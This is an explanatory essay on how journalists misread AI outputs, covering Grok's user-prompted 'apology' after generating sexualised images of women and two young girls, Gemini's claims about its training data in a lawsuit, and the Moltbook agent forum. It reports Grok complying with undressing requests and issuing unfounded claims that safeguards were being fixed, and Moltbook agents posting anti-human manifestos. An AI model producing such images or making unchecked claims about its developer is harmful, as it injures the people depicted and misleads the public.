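In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to remove women's clothes in photographs, and it often complied. On 28 December it posted a sexualised image of two young girls. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) recounts that a few days later a user told Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Grok produced a letter addressed to "Dear Community" that expressed deep regret for "a failure in safeguards" and said that xAI, Grok's developer, was reviewing the matter.

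When another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok wrote that the image was "just pixels" and that people who couldn't handle innovation should maybe log off. The attitude expressed in each letter therefore depended on the request, and neither letter was evidence of what xAI thought or planned.

Many news outlets nevertheless reported the first letter as an apology. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (Molloy, 2026) collects examples, including a Newsweek headline in which Grok "Apologizes". The text of The Hill's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* mentions that a user had asked for the apology, but the headline does not. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* also mentions the user's demand, but its headline presents the chatbot's text as an admission by the company.

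CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* described Grok as having "independently taken some responsibility". It also quoted an official from RAINN, an organisation that campaigns against sexual violence, who criticised xAI for "saying" that such cases were isolated. The sentence came from a reply that Grok had generated, but the official treated it as the company's position.

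Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, traces the error to the news agency Reuters, whose stories other newsrooms adapt. He says its journalists mistook the "Dear Community" letter for an official statement. But the early Reuters story by Mishra and Sriram (2026), *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of ‘minors in minimal clothing’*, quotes different posts, including one in which Grok wrote that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". So outlets seem to have made two related mistakes. Some reported an apology that a user had told Grok to write, and some reported Grok's answers to other users as news of what xAI was doing.

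Ball includes his own publication among those that got it wrong. He thinks the journalists saw what they expected, a statement in the usual form from an account that looked official. They wanted to report all sides, and this seemed to be the company's. Asking xAI did not help, because it replied "Legacy Media Lies" to both Reuters and the Canadian broadcaster CTV, which had asked whether a spokesperson or an AI had written the statement. But the user's request for an apology was public.

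Reuters later changed its headline and added more reporting. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) opens with a musician in Rio de Janeiro who discovered that strangers were asking Grok to put her in a bikini. Techdirt found on 7 January that most of the other misleading headlines were still online, and no outlet seems to have published a formal correction.

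Anyone who believed the 2 January claim that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem would have expected the images to stop soon. Four days later, Wired found that Grok had published, in under five minutes, at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress. According to The New York Times (2026), Grok generated more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in an earlier nine-day period. X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 January and the following week announced a ban on requests for images of real people in revealing clothing.

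Techdirt slightly overstates its case when it writes that there was no evidence at all that xAI thought anything had failed or was changing anything. Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes an xAI employee who had posted that the team was looking into tightening its safeguards, and notes that Grok's reply echoed him. The employee's post was a better source for this than Grok's reply. The article also says Grok generated a post "in response to users' questions", which is only a few words longer than "Grok said" and lets readers know where the words came from.

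Ball found a similar mistake in a lawsuit. The publishers Hachette and Cengage accuse Google of infringing copyright when it trained its Gemini model. As evidence, they cited Gemini's statement that its training data included N. K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season*. People generally know whether they have read a book, but a model can't look through its training data to see what was there. Gemini had also produced quotations from the novel, which are better evidence because anyone can compare them with the book, though the model might have learned short passages from reviews.

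### Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, software that turns a language model into a personal assistant. Within days, visitors could read agents' debates about their own consciousness, announcements of a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism, and manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity."

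*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes how the site's security failures soon gave people reasons for doubt. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open, and that about 17,000 human accounts were behind its claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most popular screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

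People may have written only a small share of Moltbook's posts but many of the ones that drew attention. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, classified 87.3 percent of the posts in its sample as AI-written and 6 percent as human, but the human posts received about 42 percent of the comments. Propensity Labs' *Humans on Moltbook* estimated that people had probably written two-thirds of the 1,000 most popular posts. That estimate is weak because it relied mostly on a language model's assessment of the writing style.

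Even when a model wrote a post, the model's owner may have told it what to write about. *No Agent's Land* points out that people also wrote the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent whose file describes it as a prophet might found a religion without further prompting.

Li tried to separate prompted posts from unprompted ones by their timing. OpenClaw agents wake at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, and decide whether to post, while a person can prompt an agent at any time. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average, so more irregular posting gives a higher score. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of about 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give a score of 1.3.

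Li treated scores below 0.5 as signs of an autonomous agent and scores above 1 as signs of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent showed signs of autonomy, 54.8 percent showed signs of human influence, and 29.9 percent were unclear.

These percentages are rough. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, regardless of what it did before. Its score will be about √(1 − *p*), so it will count as autonomous only if it posts more than 75 percent of the times it wakes. An unprompted agent that often wakes without posting would fall into the unclear group. Random silences can't push the score above 1, so they don't explain the large second group, but bursts of activity or technical faults might.

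Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7 percent of those that posted in the first six hours, which Li attributes to their owners having to step in. But Li also reports a high share of regular accounts over the first few days, and says these agents needed no help and came back before people did. The two explanations contradict each other, so the shutdown supports the method less than Li claims.

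Li also looked for the origins of six themes that had attracted attention, including consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans. None started with a clearly autonomous account, but Li could classify only four of the originating accounts by their timing. Autonomous accounts were only 15.3 percent of the total, so even if they were as likely as any others to start a theme, there would be about a 50 percent chance that none of the four was autonomous. The changes after the shutdown are somewhat more informative. Posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43 percent of the total to 0.06 percent, as we would expect if people had been encouraging them.

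Visitors could learn more about what agents can do together from the pattern of replies than from the manifestos. Nearly 94 percent of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other returned the comment only about 1 percent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 percent in human networks. Four accounts, apparently running automated scripts, produced about a third of all comments, almost all of them on one day. The agents could read and answer huge numbers of posts, but they rarely held the kind of conversation that people might imagine behind a new religion.

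### When a record is enough

Moltbook is the hardest of the four cases for the rule about records and testimony. Hundreds of thousands of its posts were public, but people who read them carefully could still be wrong about how independent the agents were. A record informs people about an agent's ability only if they can tell what the agent did and what people did for it. Anthropic's shop had a milder version of this problem. People stocked its shelves and helped it recover from bad decisions, but Anthropic described their help.

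The rule must also cover actions that consist of words. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* argues that an AI pretending to write a program has in fact written it if the program works. Similarly, a price quoted by Claudius is a real quote, because a customer could accept it. The test is whether someone can check the text against something else, such as a working program or a bank balance. When an agent on Moltbook wrote that it was conscious, readers had nothing to check the claim against. When Grok wrote that a repair was under way, readers could check the claim only against what xAI did over the following days, and the headlines appeared before then.

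A system's statements about itself can still be useful once someone has tested them. Suppose a user compared a hundred of a model's estimates of its own success with the actual results, as Barkan and colleagues did on a larger scale. The user would then know roughly how much to discount the next estimate. The reporters who quoted Grok had no similar record of how accurate its statements about xAI's plans had been.
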